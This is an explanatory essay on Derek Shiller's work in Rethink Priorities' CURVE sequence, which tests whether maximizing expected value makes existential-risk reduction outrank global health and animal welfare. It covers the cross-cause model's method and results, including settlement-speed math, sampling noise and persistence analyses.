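# Derek Shiller on whether existential-risk reduction outranks other causes

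## The claim that existential-risk reduction comes first, and Shiller's part in testing it

Cause prioritization means deciding which of the world's problems deserve money and effort first. It is a central concern of effective altruism, a movement of donors and researchers who want to do as much good as possible. They divide their resources mainly among global health, animal welfare and the reduction of existential risk (roughly, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently ruins its prospects). Many of them think that existential risk outranks everything else, because so many future lives depend on humanity's survival. In the autumn of 2023 Rethink Priorities, a think tank that studies such choices, published ten posts examining that view and the reasoning behind it. Derek Shiller wrote one of them, *Rethink Priorities' Cross-Cause Cost-Effectiveness Model* (2023), which introduces software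 for comparing the three causes. He granted that risk reduction comes out ahead in the long run, but explained why nobody should accept that result without scrutiny.

### Expected value maximization

The expected value of an action is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Expected value maximization is the rule that one should choose the action with the highest expected value. In *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?*, Laura Duffy (2023) gives an example. Option A has a 99% chance of saving 10 people, and option B has a 1% chance of saving 1,200. A is worth 0.99 × 10 = 9.9 expected lives and B is worth 0.01 × 1,200 = 12, so a maximizer would choose B, even though it has a 99% chance of saving nobody.

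Expected deaths are subtracted from expected lives saved. Duffy adds an option C, with an estimated 3% chance of saving 1,200 people and an estimated 1% chance of causing 1,800 deaths. That gives 36 − 18 = 18 expected lives saved, so C ranks above the other two options, even if the person choosing has little confidence in either percentage.

She also changes option B to offer 1.2 trillion lives at a probability of 10⁻¹¹, or one in a hundred billion, so its expected value is still 12. In *Causes and Uncertainty*, Bob Fischer and Hayley Clatterbuck (2023) trace many of the rule's odd results to the fact that a proportional rise in the stakes makes up for any fall in the chance of success.

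Philosophers have given strong arguments that following such a rule is the only rational way to choose. The rule is also convenient because it lets one compare safe investments and long shots on the same scale. When a quantity is unknown, such as how much a chicken's welfare counts against a human's, one can do the calculation with the highest and lowest plausible figures to see whether the uncertainty affects the decision.

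The sum is only as good as the numbers that go into it, however, and Fischer and Clatterbuck contrast two kinds of decision. A student deciding whether to study for an exam has two outcomes to consider, passing and failing. She knows roughly how much studying will help, and she can ignore the effect of her grade on nuclear war. A donor who hopes to improve humanity's chances over centuries can't limit the outcomes in this way. Money spent on making artificial intelligence safe is worth much less if a nuclear war is coming soon anyway, and much more if safe AI would make that war less likely.

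### Extinction risk and existential risk

Existential risk is broader than extinction risk, which is the chance that humanity dies out. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Nick Bostrom (2013) defines an existential risk as anything that threatens to end Earth-originating intelligent life prematurely or to permanently and drastically destroy its potential for desirable development. He distinguishes four classes, which he considers comparably serious. One is human extinction. In permanent stagnation, humanity survives but never comes near the technological powers it could have had. In flawed realisation, it reaches those powers, but in a dismal and irreparable way. In subsequent ruination, it reaches them in good order but then ruins its prospects.

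The difference between the two notions is clearest in a case that Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill (2021) describe in *The case for strong longtermism*. An authoritarian leader gains control of a superintelligent AI and uses it to crush all opposition. Before he dies, he hands power to the AI, with his ideology fixed as its goal. Such a regime might settle other star systems and contain an enormous population. The catastrophe could be as bad as extinction or worse, even though no extinction has occurred.

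Rethink Priorities' posts deal largely with extinction, as the team acknowledged to a reader who objected to lumping all existential risks together. In their model, Shiller and his colleagues measure the benefit of risk reduction in years of human life and assume that future beings will have the same level of welfare as people have now. The model would therefore score a vast, wretched future as highly as a vast, happy one. Its results on preventing extinction do not settle the value of work to prevent a bad future that people survive to see.

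### The argument from the size of the future

When asked to compare peace, a war that kills 99% of humanity and a war that kills everyone, most people see the largest gap between peace and the first war. The philosopher Derek Parfit thought the gap between the two wars was very much greater, because only the second would destroy humanity's whole future. Bostrom quotes this passage and estimates how many lives that future could hold. If the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and can support a billion people at a time, there is room for at least 10¹⁶ lives of normal length. Reducing the risk of existential catastrophe by one millionth of one percentage point, a probability of 10⁻⁸, would then save an expected 100 million lives. This estimate is cautious and leaves out space travel. If future minds ran on computers, Bostrom estimates that the number of future lives could reach at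 least 10⁵².

Bostrom's argument depends on ethical assumptions as well as arithmetic. He supposes that lives usually have positive value, that two similar lives are worth twice as much as one, and that it makes no difference when a life occurs or whether the person already exists. He therefore thinks reducing existential risk should be "a dominant consideration" for anyone acting out of impersonal concern for humankind. He sums this up in a rule of thumb he calls maxipok, which is to maximize the probability of an outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. He admits that other moral ends exist.

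Greaves and MacAskill give the most careful version of the argument. They defend strong longtermism, the view that the most important feature of our actions today is their effect on the far future. One objection is that an action's effects fade over time, so its near-term benefits matter most. Greaves and MacAskill reply that some states of the world tend to persist once reached. Extinction is the clearest example, because humanity will not evolve again, but a humanity that survives its early dangers can also expect to last a very long time. An action that changes the odds of extinction versus long-term survival therefore has a lasting effect.

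They then compare three ways of protecting the future with a near-term benchmark, insecticide-treated bednets against malaria, which save a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. Their main estimate of the number of future lives is 10²⁴, their low estimate is 10¹⁸, and their restricted estimate, which leaves out both space settlement and digital minds, is 10¹⁴. The figures below are expected lives gained, or their equivalent in value, per $100 spent.

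| Spending | 10²⁴ future lives | 10¹⁸ future lives | 10¹⁴ future lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting the remaining large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Strengthening health systems against pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| Reducing catastrophic risk from AI | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |
| Bednets (near-term lives only) | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

On the main and low estimates, every long-term project beats bednets, mostly by enormous margins. On the restricted estimate, only AI work does; bednets beat asteroid detection easily and pandemic work narrowly. The AI estimate is also the least secure. Greaves and MacAskill assume at least a 0.1% chance of an AI-driven catastrophe this century, and that $1 billion of well-aimed spending would avert it in 1% of the cases where it would otherwise happen. They concede that no hard quantitative evidence exists to guide such figures.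 The AI estimate also covers existential risk in the wide sense, including takeovers and permanent tyrannies, so it is not strictly an estimate about extinction.

Greaves and MacAskill's figure of 10²⁴ is an expected number, an average over possibilities weighted by probability. Being 50% sure that there will be no future people only halves such an average, while a 0.01% credence that biological humans fill the Milky Way contributes 10³² lives. Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge that the largest scenario in which one has any credence tends to drive the whole estimate. They sympathize with readers who dislike resting a case on tiny credences in speculative futures, so they also give smaller estimates.

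Longtermists often add a further premise, the time of perils hypothesis, which holds that extinction risk is high now but will fall to a low level if humanity survives the present period. Without a premise like this, a civilization saved today may perish a little later, before the enormous number of future people the argument relies on can exist.

### The CURVE sequence

The ten posts, written by Rethink Priorities' Worldview Investigations Team, are collectively titled "Causes and Uncertainty: Rethinking Value in Expectation" (CURVE). Their introduction starts from two common opinions. One is that we should set priorities by maximizing expected value, and the other is that doing so means putting existential-risk reduction ahead of all else. The team therefore set out to consider alternatives to maximization and to test whether maximization robustly favors risk reduction. It does not recommend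 any particular division of money among causes.

On the first aim, the posts cover contractualism, the moral theory that we must be able to justify our actions to those they affect. It favors the surest global health work even when something else has a higher expected value. The posts also cover three kinds of risk aversion. A special concern to avoid the worst outcomes strengthens the case for reducing existential risk, but an aversion to making no difference, or to acting on shaky probabilities, weakens the case for existential-risk projects that may well fail or do harm. In Duffy's model, even a slight aversion to making no difference made the riskier projects worse than doing nothing.

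The second aim matters more here because longtermists who are convinced maximizers can dismiss contractualism, but they cannot as easily dismiss the suggestion that maximization itself may not put existential-risk reduction first. Fischer and Clatterbuck report that risk reduction wins on some sets of assumptions but not others, and that it is difficult to show that it clearly beats all health and animal work without relying on very improbable outcomes of very large value.

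Several people did this work, and the arguments are easy to misattribute. The posts that matter most for the question of existential risk divide as follows:

- Fischer and Clatterbuck wrote the introduction.
- Arvo Muñoz Morán wrote *How bad would human extinction be?* (23 October 2023), on the value of preventing extinction under 20 different combinations of future risk and growth.
- David Rhys Bernard wrote *Charting the precipice* (24 October), on the premises behind the time of perils.
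- Duffy wrote the report on risk aversion (20 October), and also the post that asks whether risk reduction still wins when only the next few generations count.
- Shiller wrote the overview of the cross-cause model (3 November).

Rethink Priorities' *The CURVE Sequence* also includes a report on how uncertainty grows with time. It uses data spanning 1 to 20 years from development economics trials to show why someone updating on evidence may give less weight to longer-range forecasts.

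### Shiller's role and his thesis

Shiller is a philosopher on Rethink Priorities' Worldview Investigations Team. He is best known for his work on digital consciousness, the question of whether a computer system could have experiences.

Shiller wrote the sequence's overview and helped design and build the software it describes, along with Bernardo Baron, Chase Carter, Agustín Covarrubias, Marcus Davis, Michael Dickens, Duffy and Peter Wildeford. The software, called the cross-cause model or CCM, draws uncertain inputs at random many thousands of times and computes what each project would achieve in each draw. Shiller writes as "we" throughout, and the findings he reports are the team's. His overview doesn't depend on Muñoz Morán's study of how long a cut in risk lasts or on Bernard's catalog of doubts about the time of perils.

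Shiller writes that, on inputs the team finds plausible, risk-reduction projects "dominate others in expected value in the long term". He does not dispute this ranking or propose another, but he questions how far anyone can rely on it. Most of the expected value comes from extreme values of a few inputs that people know very little about, chiefly how long our descendants last and how fast they spread through space. Omitted connections between inputs could even reverse the ranking. He says this possibility "should leave us hesitant to casually accept the results of the model", but adds that, unless somebody proposes a particular connection to correct for, the model's answer "may be the best we've got".

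A reader can accept everything Shiller says and still give to existential-risk projects, but would have to defend the numbers behind the expected value rather than just cite its size. Those numbers describe events thousands of years away.

Shiller agrees with the longtermists Greaves and MacAskill that the largest scenarios drive the expected number of future people. They had already observed this, and they infer that how one spreads the rest of one's credence among smaller futures hardly matters. Shiller found the same dependence in his own team's model. He concludes that the neglected work is on the extreme values, because a somewhat arbitrary decision about where to cut off a range of possibilities can determine most of the answer.

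## Shiller's cross-cause model and what it showed

The CCM measures a project's benefit in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs) averted per $1,000 spent. Averting one DALY means gaining a year of healthy human life, or something of equal value, such as relief from animal suffering. In the 2023 version, charities that just met the standard set by GiveWell, a global health charity evaluator, averted about 21 DALYs per $1,000, while direct cash transfers averted about 2. In the comments on Rethink Priorities' post, the team warned that these health figures were accurate only to within roughly an order of magnitude.

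For health projects, Shiller and his colleagues took estimates from GiveWell and similar sources and gave each one a range. For animal projects, they worked from the number of animals affected and the size of the improvement, then applied a discount for the chance that the animals feel nothing. The best animal projects scored far higher than the best health projects. Projects to prevent extinction took the most work to model, because their value depends mainly on what happens long after they end.

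### How the model values a project against extinction

A user first enters a project's cost, its chance of having any effect, the chance that the effect is good, and how much it would change the yearly risk. The user can give ranges instead of single numbers. The software draws a value from each range and then works through four steps.

1. It decides at random whether the project succeeds, does nothing or backfires, which means raising the risk it was meant to lower.
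2. A success lowers the yearly risk by some proportion for a few decades, and a backfire raises it. The risk then returns to the level it would have had anyway.
3. The software draws whether a catastrophe or an extinction follows.
4. If the project prevented or caused such an event, the software counts the human life-years gained or lost. Otherwise it records zero.

The all-or-nothing draws in the first step record how often a project's money achieves nothing, which matters to a donor who dislikes risk. It would be simpler to take 30% off the value of a project with a 30% chance of failing, but that would give the right average while hiding this information. The draws also explain why a project can lower the probability of extinction and still score zero in nearly every sample, because usually humanity would have survived without it, and sometimes humanity dies out despite it.

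If the yearly risk of extinction is one in 1,000, or nearly 10% over a century, and a project removes a thousandth of that risk for ten years, its chance of averting extinction is 0.001 × 0.001 × 10, or one in 100,000. Such low odds follow naturally from the team's view that no single project, even one costing billions, would remove much of any major threat.

The team thought there was a serious possibility that work on AI would backfire. Its example of a very large AI project cost at least $8 billion and had about a 3% chance of success. One commenter thought 3% was far too low. A team member replied that the technical problems might be too hard for any amount of money to solve, or so easy that the money was unnecessary, and that even a good solution would face political obstacles. They conceded that a higher chance of having some effect, but a lower chance of that effect being good, was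 also plausible, since a few billion dollars would probably change something, for better or worse.

The CCM assumes that a project changes risk for only a few decades, and Muñoz Morán studied separately how much depends on this assumption. The model also covers only some of what longtermists fund. In Rethink Priorities' overview, Shiller notes that it leaves out efforts to improve institutions' decisions or to get people to care about more kinds of beings. He adds that the team may have chosen the wrong inputs or the wrong relationships between them, and that the software has no way to represent this kind of doubt. If the team overlooked something that makes the future less valuable, the results are too optimistic.

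### The 2023 defaults

At its release, the software drew 150,000 samples per run and stopped counting benefits around the year 3023. It divided the future into four eras, each with a fixed yearly risk of extinction. The Earth's capacity limited the population until the end of the third era, at about the cutoff. The default results therefore excluded space settlement and most of the future lives that Bostrom or Greaves and MacAskill counted. Shiller's statement that risk reduction wins in the long run applies when a user sets a much later cutoff.

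The thousand-year horizon was a compromise among team members who disagreed. They had hoped to supply defaults that reflected the best evidence and expert opinion, but they could not agree on them and told users to put very little trust in the numbers. One commenter noticed that a project against natural disasters scored about as well as the AI projects, although natural disasters are very unlikely to wipe out humanity. A team member explained that over a thousand years, much of the value of preventing natural disasters and pandemics came from smaller catastrophes that humanity would survive. Some longtermists found the defaults much too conservative, but none of Shiller's four lessons depends on the thousand-year cutoff.

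Soon after the release, the team promised to let users draw billions of samples and to revise some of the example projects. Rethink Priorities' *Worldview Investigations* page still lists the CCM among the team's tools, and the organization does not appear to have announced new existential-risk defaults for it. In May 2026 Rethink Priorities launched a fund that divides donations among causes, but the fund uses a separate, newer model, so its allocations are not updated CCM results.

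### Settlement speed and the time until extinction

Once a user extends the horizon, the results depend mostly on how long humanity lasts and how fast it settles space, because the settled volume grows with the cube of each. The team assumed that settlers would move outward from our solar system at a constant speed in every direction. After *T* years at speed *v*, they occupy a sphere of radius *vT*, whose volume is (4/3)π*v*³*T*³. After 50,000 years, the radius is 500 light-years at 1% of the speed of light and 5,000 light-years at 10%. The larger sphere has a thousand times the volume, and therefore a thousand times as many people if habitable systems are evenly spread and equally populated.

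Duration matters even more than speed, because life-years accumulate while the population grows. Total life-years up to extinction are (π/3)*snv*³*T*⁴, where *s* is the number of inhabited systems per unit of volume, *n* is the number of people in each, *v* is the speed of settlement and *T* is its duration. Settling space ten times as fast multiplies the total by 1,000, and lasting ten times as long multiplies it by 10,000. Putting ten times as many people in each system, or making each life ten times as good, multiplies the total value by only 10. This is why Shiller found that the value of individual lives made little difference to the results.

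The formula also shows how an unlikely possibility can dominate the expected value. Suppose someone is almost certain that settlement will be slow but gives a one-in-a-thousand chance to a speed ten times higher. That small chance contributes as much expected value as all the rest. A one-in-a-million chance of a speed a hundred times higher would contribute just as much. Shiller concludes that the expected values are high because nobody can rule such futures out. People don't know whether they can settle other systems at all, or what might kill a civilization that had already lasted a thousand years.

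The cubic rule is a simplification. A team member acknowledged that the software cannot represent other patterns of population growth in space, that it breaks down in the very distant future, and that it ignores the end of the universe.

In a comment collected in *All of Derek Shiller's Comments + Replies*, Shiller wrote that using the CCM had led him to conclude that much of the future's expected value depends on the direction it takes, not just on whether it happens. He no longer considered extinction-risk work the best option for someone worried about the long term, and he leaned toward AI policy work outside safety. The CCM cannot establish that the future's direction matters this much, because it holds welfare fixed. His view is still consistent with his earlier finding that the value of individual lives hardly matters. A tenfold change in welfare is small beside a thousandfold change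 in population as long as welfare stays positive, but if welfare were negative, the largest futures would be the worst ones.

### Averages that switch between positive and negative

When the team allowed for a long future, the average of 150,000 samples could be hugely positive in one run and hugely negative in the next. It stabilized only after billions of samples. A team member attributed the swings to cubic growth after a reader asked whether they came from dividing by a number close to zero. When results vary this much, the average takes the sign of the result that is largest in magnitude. If a quarter of the project's effects are backfires, about a quarter of runs should have a negative average.

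The same reply stated that a 1% difference in the rate of cubic growth can make a huge difference over 50,000 years. This is true of the absolute number of people but not of the proportion, because a 1% higher speed enlarges the settled volume by about 3% at any date. The swings must therefore come from samples whose speeds and lifespans differ many times over.

Another commenter offered a simpler explanation. If a project has about a one-in-100,000 chance of averting extinction, it will matter in only zero to three of a run's 150,000 samples. The software multiplies the value of the future by zero in all the others, so the run provides hardly any information about that value. The commenter's one-in-100,000 guess was reasonable, because by default a small AI project that succeeded would cut absolute risk by between one and 55 in a million.

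Such a run would contain an average of 150,000 ÷ 100,000 = 1.5 decisive samples. By the Poisson approximation, about 22% of runs would contain none. If a quarter of decisive samples are backfires and the largest sample determines the sign of the average, about 58% of runs would have a positive average and 19% a negative one, although the true expected value is positive. A billion samples would include about 10,000 decisive ones, and the roughly 7,500 successes would normally outweigh the 2,500 backfires.

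Using too few samples can also make the model underestimate a project's value. One user modeled a small project against pandemics and assumed an extremely favorable future, with settlement at 90% of the speed of light, a span of 100 million years and a yearly extinction risk of one in 100 million in the last era. The estimate never rose much above 1,000 DALYs per $1,000. The team thought that in the user's runs the project had probably prevented some catastrophes but no extinctions. When the team raised the probability of extinction, the estimates became very large.

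The commenter who raised the sampling problem also suggested fixing it by splitting the calculation in two. One part would calculate exactly how much the project changes the probability of extinction, and the other would use all 150,000 simulated samples to estimate the value of avoiding extinction. Multiplying the two results gives the expected benefit. In the example above, successes occur in 0.75 of every 100,000 samples and backfires in 0.25, so the project reduces the chance of extinction by a net 0.5 in 100,000. The expected benefit has to be positive, because the value of the future is positive in every sample.

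The developers had considered methods of this kind. When another reader asked why they needed random sampling, a team member replied that simulation can handle almost any model, while an exact calculation "will work until it doesn't". The hardest parts to calculate without sampling would have been the time until extinction across successive eras, with and without the project, and the difference between catastrophes and extinctions. Michael Dickens, one of the developers, had wondered the same thing while working on the software, but the team lacked the capacity to write reliable numerical methods. He later wrote some in his spare time but had not tried to run the CCM on them, because so much of its code relies on random samples. The team was also adding more direct calculations where it could.

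The commenter was right that the flipping is numerical noise, which better arithmetic or more samples would remove. Nothing in the developers' replies contradicts this. They used simulation for practical reasons, and Shiller wrote that the expected value is not unknowable.

Better arithmetic would not make the outcome of any one project easier to predict. Even with perfect inputs, the project would nearly always do nothing, occasionally save an enormous future and occasionally destroy one. Shiller concluded that nobody can say in advance which it will be. This is a serious problem for a donor who wants to avoid wasting money or doing harm, but not for one who maximizes expected value, as long as the average is positive. The second donor should worry about whether the inputs are right, because if their range is badly chosen, even a billion samples will produce a precise but wrong estimate.

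### Extreme values and arbitrary boundaries

Shiller was surprised that much of the expected value of even fairly ordinary projects came from rare combinations of extreme inputs. Some results were too rare and large to fit on the team's charts, yet accounted for a large share of the total. A user who looked only at typical outcomes would have missed them.

Shiller pointed out that lowering the bottom of a lognormal distribution's range can raise its average. In a lognormal distribution, the logarithm of a quantity follows a bell curve, so the quantity itself has a long tail of high values. If such a quantity has a 90% chance of lying between 0.002 and 0.87, its average is about 0.23. Suppose someone lowers the bottom of the range to 0.0000002 to be more cautious and leaves the top unchanged. The median falls from about 0.04 to 0.0004, but the average rises to about 20, because the whole distribution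 is now wider and the 5% of cases above 0.87 reach much higher.

If the quantity were a proportion, an average of 20 would be absurd, and the modeler would have to cap the distribution at 1. Settlement speed cannot exceed the speed of light, but that limit still leaves an enormous range. It is hard to name an obvious limit on the time until extinction within the period that matters. Shiller warns that when people are truly ignorant, choosing a distribution can give them false confidence that they have accounted for their ignorance.

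The newer model lets users limit the influence of extremes. Rethink Priorities' *Methodology* describes one setting that gives less and less weight to estimates above the 97.5th percentile. Users can also discount effects separately for six periods, the last of which begins 500 years from now. Both options still require a choice about where to set the limit. The team calls the 97.5% threshold a judgment call and says a different one would have changed the results.

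The time periods raise the same difficulty. The newer model assumes a time of perils and temporary changes in risk, so nearly all the expected benefit of preventing an existential catastrophe falls in the last period. A member of Rethink Priorities' team confirmed to a reader that any weight meaningfully above zero on that period gives catastrophe-prevention funds very large scores. The team limits this effect by using 14 sets of moral and empirical assumptions. Five of them, which together have 30% of the total weight, exclude everything more than 100 years away.

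### Correlations that could reverse the ranking

The CCM draws each input independently, so a sample with a high settlement speed is no more or less likely to have high values for other inputs. Shiller doubts that the real quantities are independent. Faster settlement, for instance, may go with a higher or lower risk of extinction in the far future. He also imagines that evidence for a high moral weight for shrimp might make digital minds seem more likely, and so raise the estimate of how many people each solar system could support. That could change how shrimp welfare compares with work on runaway AI.

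Shiller writes that if projects were more likely to backfire in the worlds where humanity would settle space quickly, their expected value "might turn out to be massively negative". A project could succeed most of the time and still do harm on average, because its failures would destroy much larger futures than its successes saved.

To see how strong the correlation would have to be, suppose that a quarter of possible futures involve fast settlement and are worth 1,000 units each, while the rest are worth 1. Suppose also that, among the cases in which a project decides whether humanity survives, it backfires in 25% overall. The table shows how the average result in these cases depends on which futures the backfires occur in.

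| Backfire rate with fast settlement | Backfire rate with slow settlement | Average result |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 25% | +125 |
| 40% | 20% | +50 |
| 60% | 13% | −49 |

A moderate correlation between backfiring and fast settlement reduces the project's value but leaves it positive. The value becomes negative only if the project backfires more often than it succeeds in the fast-settlement futures, which hold almost all the value. Shiller's example is possible, but he proposes no mechanism that would produce such a strong correlation, and he says it isn't obvious that the team has missed any critical correlation.

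The example also shows a limit of the commenter's fix for sampling noise. Multiplying the average change in risk by the average value of the future gives the right answer only if the two are independent. With the figures in the last row, this shortcut would still yield +125, because the overall backfire rate is still 25%. It would give the same wrong answer on every run. Correcting it would require estimating the chance of backfire separately for fast and slow settlement, which takes knowledge of the world that no sampling method can supply.

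## How long a cut in risk lasts, and what dangers follow it

Shiller's model assumes that a project changes extinction risk for only a few decades. The project's value depends on how long the change actually lasts and how dangerous the world is afterwards. Three of his colleagues studied these matters separately. Muñoz Morán calculated how much each factor affects that value, Bernard asked whether later dangers will be small, and Duffy left out the distant future.

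### The value of surviving one more year

Muñoz Morán, in *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, treats the future as a chain of years. In each year *t*, humanity dies out with probability *r*ₜ, and nothing of value happens afterwards. Otherwise it survives and adds that year's value, *v*ₜ. The expected value of the future is the sum, over all years, of the chance of surviving to that year times the year's value:

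(1 − *r*₁)*v*₁ + (1 − *r*₁)(1 − *r*₂)*v*₂ + (1 − *r*₁)(1 − *r*₂)(1 − *r*₃)*v*₃ + …

An intervention lowers the risk in some of these years, and its value is the resulting increase in the sum. The unit is the world-year, which is one year of the world as it was in 2023, when about 8 billion people each had the equivalent of 0.85 years of healthy life.

If the yearly risk *r* and the yearly value *v* never change, the sum is *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*, or roughly *v*/*r*. At a yearly risk of 0.2229%, or 20% per century, the future is worth about 450 world-years. That is about 40 billion lifetimes of 75 healthy years, far below the lowest estimate that Greaves and MacAskill used, 10¹⁴ lives.

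In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2023) concluded from this formula that if the risk stays the same in every century, removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth a tenth of a century, whether the risk is 20% or 2%. A tenth of a higher risk is a larger cut, but the future it protects is shorter, and the two effects cancel out. Removing a fixed amount of risk is worth less when the risk is high: a cut of 0.1 percentage points is worth 50 years if the risk per century is 0.2%, but only half a year if it is 20%. These results are surprising because people who think extinction is likely usually think that preventing it is all the more important.

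Thorstad found that growth in value widens the gap between low-risk and high-risk cases. If a century's value rises with the square of its number, counting ours as the first, a 10% cut in this century's risk is worth 495 centuries like ours when the risk is 2% per century, but only 4.5 when it is 20%. If the risk is 20% and every century has the same value, even a 10% cut in every future century's risk adds only five-ninths of a century's value. He argues entirely within expected value maximization, so longtermists cannot answer him by defending that rule.

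Advocates of existential-risk reduction can defend its value by appealing to a "time of perils", in which risk is high now but later falls sharply. To show why the length of this period matters, Thorstad compares two people. One has a 20% chance of dying each day this weekend, and a long life ahead if she survives. The other faces the same daily chance for a whole year. The first should spend heavily on safety, while the second will almost certainly die anyway and might do better to enjoy the time left. Thorstad then calculates the value of cutting this century's risk by 10%, assuming a risk of 20% per century during the perils and 0.01% afterwards. The cut is worth 160 centuries if the perils last two centuries, but only a tenth of a century if they last fifty.

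### How later risk and growth change the answer

Muñoz Morán works through a case with one dangerous century. The yearly risk of extinction is 0.2229% for 100 years and 0.01% after that, every year is as valuable as today's, and the universe ends after 10,000 years. The future is then worth 5,116.5 years of today's world. Halving the risk for the first five years raises this to 5,145.2, a gain of about 28.6 of these years. As a rough check, the intervention lowers the chance of extinction by about 0.56 percentage points, and 0.56% of 5,117 is close to 28.6. If the risk stayed at 0.2229% forever, the same intervention would be worth only about 2.5 years of today's world.

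Halving the risk is an extreme assumption, so he also considers a relative cut of 0.01%, which would lower a yearly risk of 0.2229% to 0.22288%. He combines four patterns of risk with five patterns of growth. The tenth century is ten times as valuable as the first with linear growth, 100 times with quadratic growth, and 1,000 times with cubic growth. Logistic growth is nearly exponential until it approaches a ceiling. The table shows the value, in world-years, of a 0.01% relative cut that lasts five years.

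| Pattern of risk | Constant value | Linear | Quadratic | Cubic | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.000498 | 0.00274 | 0.025 | 0.337 | 180 |
| Time of perils | 0.00887 | 0.911 | 182 | 54,600 | 8,620 |
| Two great filters | 0.00728 | 0.737 | 147 | 44,100 | 6,990 |
| Gradually declining | 0.000522 | 0.00312 | 0.0332 | 0.558 | 203 |

The same cut in risk is worth about 110 million times as much if humanity is in a time of perils and value grows cubically as it is if risk and value stay constant. Clatterbuck (2024), in *Cause Prioritization & Global Catastrophic Risk*, cited this gap as a reason to distrust confident claims about the value of the future. She also inferred that steering humanity toward a safer or faster-growing future might matter more than merely keeping it alive.

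Later safety adds more to the value of a cut in risk when yearly value is growing. Replacing constant risk with a time of perils multiplies the value of the cut by 18 if yearly value stays constant, but by about 160,000 if it grows cubically, because the most valuable years come late and a civilization in constant danger seldom reaches them. The time-of-perils figures depend on the risks assumed in the worked example. If the later risk were 0.1% a year instead of 0.01%, the 54,600 world-years would shrink to about 6.5, because under cubic growth value varies roughly with the fourth power of how long humanity can expect to last, as it does in Shiller's formula for settling space.

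The speed of growth matters just as much. Muñoz Morán himself calls it "quite optimistic" to suppose that the next century will be eight times as valuable as this one and the century after that 27 times as valuable. He says somebody might find it more realistic to assume cubic growth a thousand times slower. The time-of-perils figure would then be about 0.012 world-years, barely more than with no growth.

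A great filter is a period of unusually high risk that a civilization must get through to last. The time of perils scenario has only one, but Muñoz Morán points out that others could follow, such as escaping a dying sun or meeting hostile aliens. Adding a second filter lowers the value of the five-year cut by only about a fifth, which makes sense if that filter, like the first, has a one-in-five chance of killing humanity. Ten more such filters, all early, would remove nearly 90% of the value, but several thousand world-years would remain under cubic growth. A few later crises therefore weaken the longtermist case much less than a permanent moderate risk does.

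All 20 results are finite, even in a universe that lasts forever, because the risk never falls to zero and value never grows exponentially without limit. A commenter in *Why are these expected values finite even in the limit?* noted that someone unsure of the lowest level that risk will reach could let it come arbitrarily close to zero, and the average over all those possibilities could then be infinite. Shiller found the same difficulty with extreme values, since the answer depends on where one stops the range.

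### Persistence

Even a brief cut in risk can have permanent effects, because preventing extinction this year lets humanity live on in later years. Persistence is the number of years an intervention keeps risk lower, and each of those years is another chance to prevent extinction. The next table shows the value, in world-years, of a 0.01% relative cut in risk.

| Persistence | Constant risk, constant value | Constant risk, cubic growth | Time of perils, cubic growth |
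|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.0000999 | 0.0674 | 10,900 |
| 5 years | 0.000498 | 0.337 | 54,600 |
| 50 years | 0.00474 | 3.37 | 546,000 |
| 500 years | 0.0302 | 33.3 | 1,290,000 |
| 2,000 years | 0.0443 | 98.3 | 2,020,000 |

In every scenario, a cut in risk that lasts 50 years is worth about 50 times as much as one that lasts a single year. Extending the cut from 50 years to 2,000 makes it worth only 9 times as much if risk and value stay constant, and only 4 times as much in a time of perils with cubic growth. At a constant risk of 0.2229% a year, humanity has only about a 1% chance of surviving 2,000 years, so protection in the last of those years rarely helps anyone. In a time of perils, most of the danger passes within a century, so there is little left to remove. If risk is constant but value grows, the same extension makes the cut worth 16 to 29 times as much, because the few futures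 that last contain so much of the value.

Muñoz Morán doubts that the effects of many interventions last more than 50 years. A law restricting the computing power available to AI developers might last only until the next election. A shield against asteroids could work for thousands of years, but he thinks measures that cut risk both drastically and for a long time are rare. Political and technological change can also weaken an intervention's effects, or somebody else may do the same thing a little later. If a project lowers risk for ten years, but another group would have achieved the same result in year five, it's unclear how much credit the project deserves for the remaining years. He presents the 50-year limit as an empirical hypothesis and has no data on how long projects' effects have lasted.

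In its summary of Muñoz Morán's work, Rethink Priorities concludes that great value requires relatively high persistence. *Rethink's CURVE Sequence*, an outside review, likewise lists persistent effects, fast growth and few periods of high risk as conditions that overwhelming value may need. Muñoz Morán's table does not support making persistence a requirement, since it values a cut lasting a single year at 10,900 world-years under a time of perils with cubic growth. The text of his report also differs from the table on persistence of up to 50 years, giving an upper end of two billion world-years where the table gives 546,000.

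Neither he nor Shiller converts these results into money, but they can be compared with donations to charities at GiveWell's standard, which averted about 21 DALYs per $1,000 in Shiller's model. A world-year contains 8 billion × 0.85 = 6.8 billion years of healthy life. Under constant risk and value, the five-year cut is worth 0.000498 × 6.8 billion, or about 3.4 million DALYs. At that rate, the charities would need about $160 million to avert as many. The equivalent sum is about $2.9 billion under a time of perils with constant value, about $109 billion under constant risk with cubic growth, and about $18 quadrillion under a time of perils with cubic growth. The last sum is more than a hundred times the world's yearly economic output.

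No plausible cost could cancel an advantage of that size, and if the cut in risk lasted one year instead of five, the advantage would only be divided by five. A short duration alone therefore doesn't defeat the case for existential-risk reduction. Persistent risk after the cut, combined with slow growth, weakens the case far more, although logistic growth to a high enough ceiling gives large values even under constant risk.

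### Reasons to doubt the time of perils

People who think extinction risk is high usually blame new technology. Thorstad points out that future technology will be even more powerful, so they need a reason to expect the risk to fall. One reason they give is that humanity will become wiser, for example by cooperating more. But if everyone united, the group whose interests a government considers would grow only twentyfold for a country with 5% of the world's people, and less than sevenfold for China or India, which each have more than 15%. The case for astronomical value needs risk to fall by a factor many times larger.

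An economic model by Leopold Aschenbrenner gives another reason to expect risk to fall. As people grow richer, extra consumption benefits them less and survival matters more to them, so they should spend more on safety until risk falls toward zero. Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments, but he objects that consumption drives the risk in the model, whereas people who fear extinction mostly blame technology. Safety research can also be dangerous, because a device built to deflect asteroids from Earth could also send them toward it. The result also assumes that societies spend the optimal amount on safety, although each country would rather leave the expense to others.

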